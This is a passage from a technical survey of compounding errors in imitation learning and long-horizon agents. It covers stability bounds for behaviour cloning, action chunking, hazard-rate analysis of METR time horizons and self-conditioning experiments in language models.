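If each state follows predictably from the one before, earlier observations do help. An imitator that uses all of them quickly infers its current state, and its total loss stays on the order of δ at any horizon. Its errors should come mostly in the first few steps of a run, whereas when states change randomly, errors can come at any step where the observation is misleading.

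The same team tested how losses grow with the horizon on a simulated two-legged walker, dog and humanoid, all with continuous actions. The expert received the full physical state, while the imitators, trained by imitation alone, received the last three camera images. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps, with five training runs at each length. They rescaled the rewards so that a perfect run always earned the same total, and divided each loss by the average error in predicting the expert's actions. Any remaining growth would then point to compounding errors. The clones' losses grew strongly with the horizon, and DAgger's grew less.

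Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks where the clone could represent the expert. From this contrast, Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification may matter more than a shortage of recordings. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two separate studies that may differ in other ways. A more direct test would be to train two clones on the same recordings, one with camera images and the other with the full physical state.

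If two situations produce identical images, neither more demonstrations nor DAgger's labels will let the robot tell them apart. An extra sensor can, and so can a longer memory if the task is predictable enough. When the researchers added random disturbances to the humanoid's movements, giving DAgger's student more than two images did not help.

Choosing a different expert can also help. In a version of the task with a fixed level of disturbance, some experts trained under stronger disturbances were better to copy than the expert trained at that level. Their actions were easier to predict from images, and their students earned more reward, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. A likely reason is that an expert used to disturbances acts in much the same way in similar states, so confusing those states does less harm.

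An expert with complete information also never needs to gather it. An operator who already knows that the dishwasher is full will not open it to check, so the demonstrations contain no example of checking. In a sampled trajectory, a robot trained on them would carry a plate to a full dishwasher without hesitation and get stuck there.

### Copying the previous action

Imitators can also fail because their input contains something that predicts the expert's action but doesn't cause it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this *causal confusion* in 2019. The braking car that Spencer and colleagues describe is one example.

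Suppose an operator moves the arm in one direction for 50 steps before each change of direction. A policy that repeats the previous action matches the operator's action on 49 of every 50 steps, but when it runs on its own it never changes direction. Song and colleagues note the same "latching" effect in clones that receive the expert's past actions as input.

In a recorded run, this fault appears as an action that continues well past the point where the expert would have stopped. An engineer can also find it in held-out recordings by scoring only the steps where the expert changed its action. The repeating policy scores 98% overall but zero on those steps. More ordinary demonstrations would not help, since the previous action predicts the next one equally well in all of them. DAgger's labels can help because they cover states where the previous action was wrong.

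## Stability and continuous actions

If an operator turns a robot's wrist joint by 0.500 radians and the robot would have turned it by 0.501, this difference counts as much as a turn in the wrong direction in a bound that counts disagreements. With continuous actions, such tiny disagreements can occur at every step.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* gives a simple example in which the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the expert's action changes no faster than the state does. From n noise-free examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the expert's action, yet it may still disagree with the expert every time. Its error rate ε is then 1, and Ross and Bagnell's bound of H²ε is larger than the most the learner could lose. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues fails for the same reason, because the Hellinger distance between two deterministic policies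 is at its maximum whenever their actions differ, however slightly.

Rounding the actions to a grid would make agreement possible again, but it leaves a small error at every step. The harm depends on whether these errors grow or shrink as the trajectory continues.

### How a small deviation grows or shrinks

Suppose the robot's gripper is 0.001 metres from where the operator would have put it. If this deviation grows by 5% at each step, it reaches 0.001 × 1.05^100, or about 0.13 metres, after 100 steps. After 200 steps it would reach about 17 metres, although in a kitchen an obstacle would stop the arm long before that.

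If deviations shrink by 5% a step instead, the robot can make a fresh error of 0.001 metres at every step and stay close to the operator's path. The errors add up to at most

0.001 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02 metres,

however long the run.

*Stability* describes this rate. Take any two starting states and any two sequences of actions. A system is exponentially stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and q < 1 such that the distance between the two runs after t steps is at most

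C × q^t × (starting distance) + C × the sum over earlier steps k of q^(t−k) × (difference between the actions at step k).

In the shrinking example, C = 1 and q = 0.95. A larger C allows a deviation to grow for a while before it shrinks.

A system is stable in open loop if deviations shrink when the actions are fixed in advance. It is stable under a policy if they shrink while that policy chooses the actions. A broom balanced on a palm is unstable in open loop but can be stable if a skilled person moves their hand in response to its tilt.

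A long horizon poses little risk to an imitator that keeps the system stable. For such an imitator, if each step's reward changes no faster than the state and action do, the imitation gap is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − q) times the sum of the imitator's action errors over the expert's states, where L is the most that the imitator's action can change per unit change in state. With C = 1, q = 0.95 and L = 1, the multiplier is 60 at any horizon. However, a close copy of an expert can fail to keep the system stable even when the expert does.

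### An exponential lower bound

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove this for continuous states and actions and an agent trained by imitation alone. They construct a family of tasks in which the system is stable both in open loop and under the expert. The expert is smooth and always takes the same action in a given state. Even so, for any learning method that returns a "simple" policy, at least one task in the family produces an imitation gap of at least

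constant × the smaller of 1.05^H × ε and a fixed cap.

In this formula, ε is the size of the action error a good learner can achieve on the expert's states. The cap is lower for policies whose actions can change more sharply with the state.

A policy is simple if it uses only the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. A smooth network trained on squared error is one example. The bound holds however the learner uses the recordings, even if it knows the rewards, as long as it can't act in the real system.

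When deviations grow exponentially, reducing the initial error delays failure only a little. A deviation that grows 5% per step takes about 47 steps to grow tenfold, so making the initial error ten times smaller delays the same failure by only about 47 steps.

### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two systems that the recordings cannot tell apart. With one choice of the construction's parameter, each has a state made of two numbers, x and y, and two actions, u and v:

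System A: next x = 1.2x + 0.3y + u, next y = −0.3x + 0.6y + v

System B: next x = −0.95x + 0.3y + u, next y = 0.6y + v

Both systems are stable if the actions are zero. In system A, a positive x pushes y down, and the lower y then pulls x back.

In both systems, the expert's action u includes the term −0.3y, which cancels the effect of y on x. If x starts at zero, it stays there, and the recordings from the two systems look identical. The experts would respond differently to a nonzero x, adding −1.2x to u in system A and +0.95x in system B, but x is always zero in these recordings.

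An imitator that copies the recorded behaviour also cancels the effect of y on x. In system A, that effect was the only thing pulling x back, so the imitator needs its own response to x, which we can write as ax. Each step then multiplies x by 1.2 + a in system A and by a − 0.95 in system B. System A is stable only if a lies between −2.2 and −0.2, and system B only if it lies between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges don't overlap, so no value of a stabilizes both systems. The best compromise, a = −0.125, lets the deviation grow by 7.5% a step in either system.

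The imitator could keep both systems stable by doing nothing, but it would then depart from the expert on the recorded states and incur a fixed loss. The theorem includes a cap because an imitator can avoid the instability by accepting this loss.

In the full construction, half the runs start in a separate region, where the correct first action follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate. The learner's error there causes the initial deviation of x from zero. The argument also requires that the learner does not know how the system works, because if it knew which system it faced, it could consider only policies that stabilise that one.

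Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a system built this way. As training continued, the cloned network's error on held-out recordings fell while its error when acting on its own rose. Purely random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system damped their effects. These results show that behaviour can worsen while validation loss falls, but they give little evidence of how often this happens, because the system was designed to be hard.

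If the system is unstable in open loop, the growth factor in the lower bound rises from 1.05 to 2 per step, and the bound applies to every kind of policy. An error of 0.001 then grows to about 1 in ten steps. This version of the bound requires a high-dimensional state, with about 61 dimensions for a horizon of 1,000.

### An unstable direction in a plasma

A similar blind spot can arise in a physical system. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (Xia, Li and Mou, 2026) studies a simplified model of the plasma in a fusion reactor. The expert applies an electric field that exactly cancels the plasma's own. In the paper's example, the initial disturbance is a wave of one particular length. A shorter wave would also grow if something triggered it, but nothing in the expert's runs ever triggers one.

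Xia and colleagues consider a clone that matches the expert except for a tiny constant error in the shape of the shorter wave. The clone's loss on the expert's runs can be arbitrarily small, yet the electric field grows by about 29% per unit of time until it is large. Making the error ten times smaller delays this by about nine units of time. Their theorem proves that a clone with a low cloning loss can be unstable, but because they built the clone by hand, it doesn't show that training would produce one.

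The same paper proves that, for finite-dimensional linear systems, a small enough cloning loss does guarantee stability if the expert's states vary in every direction.

### What escapes the bound

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a related result for nonlinear systems. If the expert's states are spread smoothly around its usual path, so that the recordings cover every direction, a smooth clone's gap is at most proportional to H times its summed action error, plus a small extra term. The system must be stable under the expert, but not necessarily in open loop.

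A less simple policy can also defeat the two-system construction. A policy with memory could identify the system from what happens to x after a small deviation, since x keeps its sign in A and changes sign in B. Policies that change abruptly with the state, or whose randomness depends on the state, can also defeat it. A weaker lower bound still holds for a broad class of smooth random policies, but the large errors behind it occur only in very rare runs, which a small sample would probably miss.

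### Executing several actions without looking

Many robot policies predict a *chunk* of several future actions and carry out some of them before observing the system again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can keep errors from compounding when the system is stable in open loop. Because the actions within a chunk don't respond to new observations, they cannot cancel the system's own damping the way the imitator's actions did in system A.

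The chunk has to be long enough for this damping to outweigh any increase in the deviation caused by replanning. Suppose replanning from a slightly wrong position can enlarge a deviation at most fivefold, and the system then shrinks it by 5% a step. After 32 steps, the deviation is at most 5 × 0.95^32, or about 0.97, times its size before replanning. With shorter chunks, it could grow from one chunk to the next.

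For long enough chunks, the theorem bounds the squared deviation from the expert's run, at any horizon, by a constant times the squared action error on the recordings. It covers continuous actions and training by imitation alone. It assumes that the learned policy would be stable in the model of the system that the policy implicitly uses to plan a chunk. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training does not automatically ensure this stability.

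One experiment tested chunking on Tool Hang, a simulated robot task that requires a precise insertion. The expert was a trained policy with access to the full state, so hidden information could not explain the results. With 100 expert runs for training, success rose sharply when the robot carried out slightly longer chunks of actions before replanning. Predicting a long chunk but replanning after every action did not give the same benefit.

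On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task that is unstable in open loop, chunking made performance much worse. Robot arms often have a low-level controller that steers the hand towards a commanded position, which can make the system the policy controls stable, but HalfCheetah has no such controller.

### Disturbing the expert during recording

For systems unstable in open loop, Zhang and colleagues change the recordings instead. The expert chooses an action, the system carries it out with a small random disturbance, and the recording keeps the action the expert intended. The expert then has to correct the deviation, which gives the learner examples of recovery. In the two-system example, the disturbance would push x away from zero and reveal which response the expert uses.

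These recordings contain no wrong labels, unlike the noisy ones that Sriraman and colleagues studied. This difference mattered on HalfCheetah, where training on the disturbed actions severely hurt performance, while training on the intended ones improved it.

Some recordings should remain undisturbed, because disturbed runs drift away from the expert's normal path. If half the recordings are disturbed and a smooth expert keeps a smooth system stable, the theorem bounds the squared deviation by a constant times H times the squared action error on the mixed recordings. This bound grows linearly in H instead of exponentially. The disturbances don't have to explore every direction equally, since they move the system furthest in the directions where the imitator's own errors would also grow fastest.

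In the HalfCheetah experiments, this method performed about as well as DAgger, although it collected all its data before training and never ran the learner. The exact share of clean recordings mattered little once there were enough disturbed ones. On a simulated humanoid, simple noise was more reliable than the methods that collected data in several rounds. But random pushes may be unacceptable when a robot is holding a plate, and Zhang and colleagues note that uniform noise may not suit highly dexterous tasks.

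### Measuring growth one state at a time

The chunking theorem assumes that the same constants C and q apply in every state. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested this on 12 simulated manipulation tasks with continuous actions. At each chosen state, he disturbed one action by about the size of a trained policy's typical error, then replayed the remaining actions unchanged. He repeated this with eight random disturbances and fitted a growth rate to the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed runs.

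He called a state stable if the deviation clearly shrank, unstable if it clearly grew, and unresolved otherwise. The table gives results for states from the demonstrations in four of the tasks, as percentages of all the states tested.

| Task | Stable, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Stable, 8 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lift | 0.0 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 69.7 |
| Tool Hang | 1.4 | 31.3 | 1.2 | 65.6 |
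| Coffee | 5.5 | 18.4 | 5.2 | 42.0 |
| Open Cabinet | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 74.4 |

Stable states were rare in every task and over both windows. The share of unstable states depended heavily on the window, because the runs usually separated quickly over the first few steps and then stayed about the same distance apart. If the robot's commands are relative movements, one wrong movement would leave the arm displaced for the rest of the replay, which may explain why the distance levelled off.

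The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because the paper defines the cutoff inconsistently. It describes the cutoff as a doubling or halving over the window, but its published percentiles instead fit a fixed cutoff of about 4% a step, which it also gives in places. The sharp early growth does not depend on the cutoff, because it is visible in the fitted rates themselves.

Goyal then let trained policies replan after every step. With replanning, the deviation often no longer clearly grew, but it rarely shrank. Only 3 to 88 states per task were clearly stable, while hundreds were not.

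These measurements conflict with the assumption that a single decay rate describes a whole task, even in Tool Hang, where Zhang and colleagues found that chunking helped. They don't contradict the theorem, which is conditional on that assumption. They also don't fully rule out the assumption, since a large C permits early growth and a 24-step window might end before a slow decline becomes visible. But a guarantee with such a large C would require longer chunks and give a weaker bound.

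### Expert corrections and the value of chunks

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different explanation for why chunking helps. A human operator may pause for a moment or line up a part several times before inserting it. A policy that sees only the last two camera frames can't tell how long it has been pausing, so it may pause forever. Executing a long chunk carries it through to the next stage.

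To test this, they trained policies to attach a leg to a simulated table, using continuous actions. Each policy copied one of two scripted experts. The first expert acted only on what the policy could see, while the second had hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements. Policies that copied the first did best when they replanned after every action, and those that copied the second did best with action chunks of intermediate length. In three other tasks, the same contrast appeared between policies that copied scripted experts without hidden memory and policies that copied human operators.

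The team then tested whether chunks also helped by limiting compounding error. If so, teaching the policy to recover should favour shorter chunks. The researchers marked the point in each failed run where an expert should have stepped in, reset the simulation to that point and recorded a correction. They started from policies trained on 200 demonstrations and ran three rounds of 40 corrections for each of five chunk lengths. The best chunk length became slightly shorter for the expert without hidden memory, but did not change noticeably for the expert with it.

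The amount of data affected the best chunk length more when data were scarce. With only 100 demonstrations from the expert without hidden memory, the best policy carried out four actions at a time. From 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, the preference for short chunks grew only slightly. Zeng and colleagues conclude that compounding error influences the best chunk length when data are scarce, but that the expert's hidden memory matters more otherwise. They tested this directly on one task, and 120 corrections may not have removed all the compounding error.

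Giving the policy more history also reduced the need for chunks. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden pauses, policies given 12 to 20 frames reached 93.2% success with chunks of fewer than four actions. The best two-frame policy reached 90.6% with chunks of six actions.

The Tool Hang result is harder to reconcile with this account, because the expert acted only on the visible state. Zeng and colleagues suggest a small training set as one explanation, which fits their result with 100 demonstrations. They also suggest that discarding the expert's failed runs could have made its recorded behaviour depend on the past. That seems doubtful for an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, since removing runs does not change the actions recorded in the rest.

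Zeng and colleagues' results mostly limit the chunking theorem's scope rather than contradict it. Chunks can prevent exponential error growth in a stable system, but a policy trained on enough data may have little error growth to prevent, in which case chunking hurts it by delaying its reactions.

### Which states to test, and for how long

An engineer can apply Goyal's method to the table-clearing robot by disturbing one action and comparing the disturbed run with an undisturbed one. The result from one state may not apply to another. A small error that has no effect while the arm moves through free space may jam a plate as it enters the dishwasher rack, so the test has to include states from late in the task. The robot also has to replan exactly as often during the test as it will in use.

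Camera images and joint readings can help choose those states. Goyal's predictors ranked an unstable state above a stable one 63% to 94% of the time in demonstrations and policy runs, depending on the task.

Growth rates measured over a short window can overstate or understate long-run growth. For example, a deviation that grows by 10% a step for eight steps and then stops growing has only roughly doubled, but extrapolating its initial rate to 100 steps would predict growth by a factor of nearly 14,000. Over 24 steps, its average growth rate is only about 3% a step.

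Slow growth causes the opposite error. A deviation that grows by 1% per step is only 27% larger after 24 steps, and Goyal's test would leave it unresolved. If the growth continued for the full 1,000 steps, the deviation would reach about 21,000 times its initial size.

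## How the chance of failure changes during a run

Failure rates from short trials can be very misleading about longer runs. Suppose the table-clearing robot fails in 1% of trials that stop at step 100. Over the full 1,000 steps, it might fail in 3% of runs or in 63%, depending on how its hazard changes during the run.

The *hazard* at step t, written h(t), is the probability of failing at that step given no failure before it. The *survival probability*, S(t), is the probability of getting through step t without having failed. A run has to get through every step in turn, so

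S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

The table compares three robots that look identical in a 100-step trial.

| Hazard | Failed by step 100 | Failed by step 1,000 | Hazard at step 100 | Hazard at step 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Falling | 1% | 3% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 63,000 |
| Constant | 1% | 9.5% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Rising | 1% | 63% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 |

The numbers come from a Weibull curve, a standard formula in survival analysis, with S(t) = exp(−0.01 × (t/100)^k). The shape parameter k is 0.5 for the falling hazard, 1 for the constant one and 2 for the rising one. The hazard can fall if most faults, such as a badly adjusted camera, cause failures soon after the start. It can rise if mistakes accumulate or if the hardest steps come last.

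### From one step to a whole run

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and every step has to be right, it completes H steps with probability p^H. At p = 0.99, this probability falls below one half at 69 steps (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues trace similar assumptions to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

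Sinha and colleagues also use the formula to argue, more hopefully, that a small increase in p can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. The longest task that an agent completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, so raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the length it completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. A short test might not detect this improvement of less than one percentage point.

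The formula assumes that errors are independent, that they occur at a constant rate, and that the agent never repairs one. Each assumption can be wrong, and the effect on a long run depends heavily on which one is.

Errors are not independent if some runs are harder than others. Suppose one kitchen in ten is badly lit, and the robot errs at 1 step in 1,000 in those kitchens and never in the others. Its average error rate is still 1 in 10,000, but 93.7% of full runs are free of errors, compared with the 90.5% given by p^H. The hazard in each kitchen stays constant, but the overall hazard falls from 1 in 10,000 at the start to about 1 in 25,000 at step 1,000, because the runs still free of errors come increasingly from well-lit kitchens.

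Recovering from errors can greatly improve an agent's chance of surviving a long run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a model in which a clean run picks up an error with probability q per step. A contaminated run recovers with probability r per step or fails with probability b. If q = 0.001, b = 0.01 and the agent never recovers, about 41% of runs survive 1,000 steps. With r = 0.09 and the same q and b, about 91% survive. The formula p^H, with p = 1 − q, would give 37% in both cases. Long-run survival in this model depends mainly on r, and an agent has to notice an error before it can recover from it.

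In the same model, the hazard can rise without the agent getting any worse. Without recovery, the hazard of outright failure rises from about 1 in 10,000 at step 10 to about 1 in 1,000 by the end, because a growing share of the surviving runs contain an unrepaired error, such as the pan handle that jams the dishwasher door.

Real agents show some evidence of delayed failures and dependent errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents, in which failures tended to begin early and show symptoms late. In repeated runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual sequence if the previous call had done so. That figure adjusts for differences between models and tasks, but the departures were not assigned at random, so a confusing stretch of a task could cause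 several in a row without any of them causing the next.

### Errors planted in a model's history

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors cause later errors by planting some themselves. They used a task that requires no knowledge or planning from the language model. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn supplies a word, and the model has to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers scored each turn against the model's own previous total, so one wrong total did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

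The first experiments tested models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half the runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. A constant success rate would have to be below 95.5% per turn to produce that result, which is inconsistent with a nearly perfect first turn. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Larger models lasted for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge.

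Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could cause this decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, which the researchers call *self-conditioning*. A hard stretch of the task cannot explain this effect, because the researchers set the error rate themselves.

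Increasing model size fixed only the loss of accuracy caused by length. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history had no errors, but planting errors in that history still made them less accurate. This is probably because a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of wrong answers. Exposure bias in cloned language models works in much the same way.

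Reasoning before each answer made the Qwen3 models much less sensitive to earlier errors. At turn 100, they were about as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Developers had used reinforcement learning to teach these models to think, which may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. The models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers, which could also explain the result. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Deleting old turns from the history also helped models that did not think, which suggests that reinforcement learning is not the only remedy. Asking a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem.

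Another test measured the longest list of words that a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. Among models that reasoned first, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These are 2025 models, and addition is an unusually tidy task with only one right answer. But Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, including the simulated household ALFWorld and the shopping site WebShop.

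The bounds for behaviour cloning do not directly cover the thinking models, because reinforcement learning also shaped their behaviour. Results from the models that answered immediately do not isolate the effect of cloning either, since developers usually add some reinforcement learning to models that follow instructions.

### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI evaluation non-profit METR, defines an agent's 50% *time horizon* as the length of task that the agent completes about half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, so a time horizon is measured in human minutes or hours, not in the number of steps H. An agent with a two-hour time horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less time.

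The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in programming and related fields. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR times skilled people on the tasks and normally runs the agent six times on each one. It then fits a logistic curve for the agent's probability of success against the logarithm of human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way.

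*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) uses a larger task suite than before, and most of the new estimates fell within the uncertainty of the old ones. By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable even with this suite. Its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extends the measurements. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

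These curves compare different tasks, whereas a hazard describes successive steps of one run. Suppose an agent completes 80% of ten-minute tasks and 50% of one-hour tasks. It may make all its fatal mistakes in the first minute of the one-hour tasks, by choosing an approach that cannot work. The drop in success would then reflect harder choices at the start of longer tasks, rather than mistakes made after minute 10.

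*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, follows individual runs for up to 20 steps. It estimates the probability that an agent makes its first claim at each step, given that it has made none before. A claim ends the episode, and agents that never make one count as having survived to step 20. This probability is a hazard within a run, although it is the hazard of making a claim rather than of failing a task.

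### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord connected the two kinds of curve with a simple assumption. Ord's *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

2^(−t / 50% time horizon),

so the 50% time horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with an even chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord's rationale is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the task. This is the p^H argument with human minutes in place of steps.

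The model predicts that the 80% time horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate for the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, and Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits the half-life model much less well. On the original suite, METR put its 50% time horizon at 289 minutes, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% time horizon of about 93 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's figure for the 80% horizon was 27 minutes. For a 27-minute task, the half-life model predicts 94% success rather than 80%.

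However, METR's figures of 27 and 289 minutes both come from one fitted curve with only two adjustable parameters, not from separate measurements of success at each length. Unexpected failures on very short tasks or successes on very long ones can flatten the whole curve and push the two points apart. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) lists the choice of curve and the mix of tasks among the main sources of uncertainty. Only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, so the mix of tasks often leaves estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Noise could therefore account for part of the gap between 27 and 93 minutes.

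### When some tasks are harder than others

Differences between tasks could account for the rest. For example, 40% of tasks at every length might be hard for the agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other 60% easy, with a half-life of 18 hours. At 27 minutes, the agent would complete about 54% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones, or 80% overall. At 289 minutes, it would complete almost none of the hard tasks and 83% of the easy ones, or 50% overall. These totals match both of METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, even though the hazard is constant within every task. Ord warned in his original article that mixing easy and hard tasks could have this effect.

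Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if the 80% time horizon on a fitted logistic curve is at most a quarter of the 50% time horizon, some mixture of constant hazards produces exactly that curve. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 is 0.09, so its two time horizons are evidence against a single half-life for all tasks, but not against a constant hazard within each task.

Tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes GPT-5's 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in six out of six runs on only about 1.6% of tasks.

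Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In survival terms, the nearly flat part of the curve looks like a hazard close to zero, although it may only mean that the 30-minute tasks in this suite are little harder for AI than the 2-minute ones.

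### Does the hazard fall?

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter k was significantly below 1 for every model. It was typically about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Taken at face value, this means that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets, and that this effect is stronger in humans.

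Zhao's results cast doubt on that reading, because mixing tasks of different difficulty lowers the fitted k. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard (k = 1) but tasks differed in difficulty, the fitted k was 0.53. If the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length, as Zhao assumes, a fitted k of 0.6 shows only that k within each task is at least 0.6, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising.

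The choice of curve also affects estimates of time horizons at high reliability. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull gives a 99% time horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord concludes that 99% time horizons are very uncertain.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of the same task provide information that a curve across tasks does not. If a task's hazard is constant, the probability that two runs both succeed equals the probability that one run of a task twice as long succeeds. If the hazard rises with k = 2, the equivalent single run is 1.4 times as long, because failures come faster towards the end. If it falls with k = 0.5, the equivalent run is four times as long. In general the factor is 2^(1/k), and it still holds after averaging over easy and hard tasks if their mix does not change with length.

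Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that allows a similar check with four runs. Under a constant hazard, the task length at which all four runs succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary 50% time horizon. The measured length was shorter by a factor of only 2.33 on average on METR's original suite, and by 2.39 on the larger suite. In Zhao's model these factors correspond to a k of about 1.6, so the hazard rises.

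Zhao's own estimates use pairs of runs. In one analysis, Zhao paired only runs that METR started at different times, to avoid temporary faults that might affect several runs at once. The estimated k was clearly above 1 for all five of the strongest models in the original suite, and for three of the five strong models for which this comparison was possible in the larger suite. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only the tasks in the larger suite for which METR had timed people, none of the ten strongest models showed a clearly rising hazard. None of the main analyses clearly showed a falling hazard for any model.

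This evidence weakens the case for a falling hazard but does not establish that the hazard rises. The calculation assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that lasts longer. If two-hour tasks are more than twice as hard for the agent from the outset, k would exceed 1 even if the hazard never rose within a run. Shared faults could also make repeated runs have the same outcome too often, which would raise the estimate of k.

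The recent models in these data were also trained with reinforcement learning, so a rising or falling hazard would neither confirm nor refute the theory of cloning. METR also scores only whether an agent completes each task, and does not compare the agent with an expert whose actions it copied.

Zhao suggests giving agents longer and longer opening portions of the same task, with repeated runs at each length, to test whether agents that haven't yet failed become more likely to fail as the task goes on. Planting errors in some of the runs could then show how much of any rise comes from earlier mistakes, and how often agents recover from them.

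## Judging an agent without running it

To measure how the table-clearing robot's hazard changes over 1,000 steps, an engineer needs many full runs, and someone has to put the dishes back after each one. It takes less work to score the robot's predictions on held-out recordings of the operator, to reweight runs that another policy has already made, or to let the robot act inside a simulator learned from data.

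### Error on held-out recordings

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, used imitation learning alone to train 45 networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. The networks produced a continuous steering angle, while the expert program controlled the throttle and brake. The researchers saved each network at several stages of training, measured each saved version's mean squared steering error on held-out recordings, and sent it on 25 trips through an unfamiliar town. Among the half of the saved versions with the lowest error, the correlation between error and success rate had a magnitude of only 0.39.

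The correlation depended heavily on the choice of recordings. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included disturbances to the expert's steering, and to 0.77 when they included images from two extra cameras angled left and right. Both changes add views that a car would have after drifting slightly off course.

Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The network that crashed made a brief, large steering error in a turn, which hardly affects an average over hours of driving.

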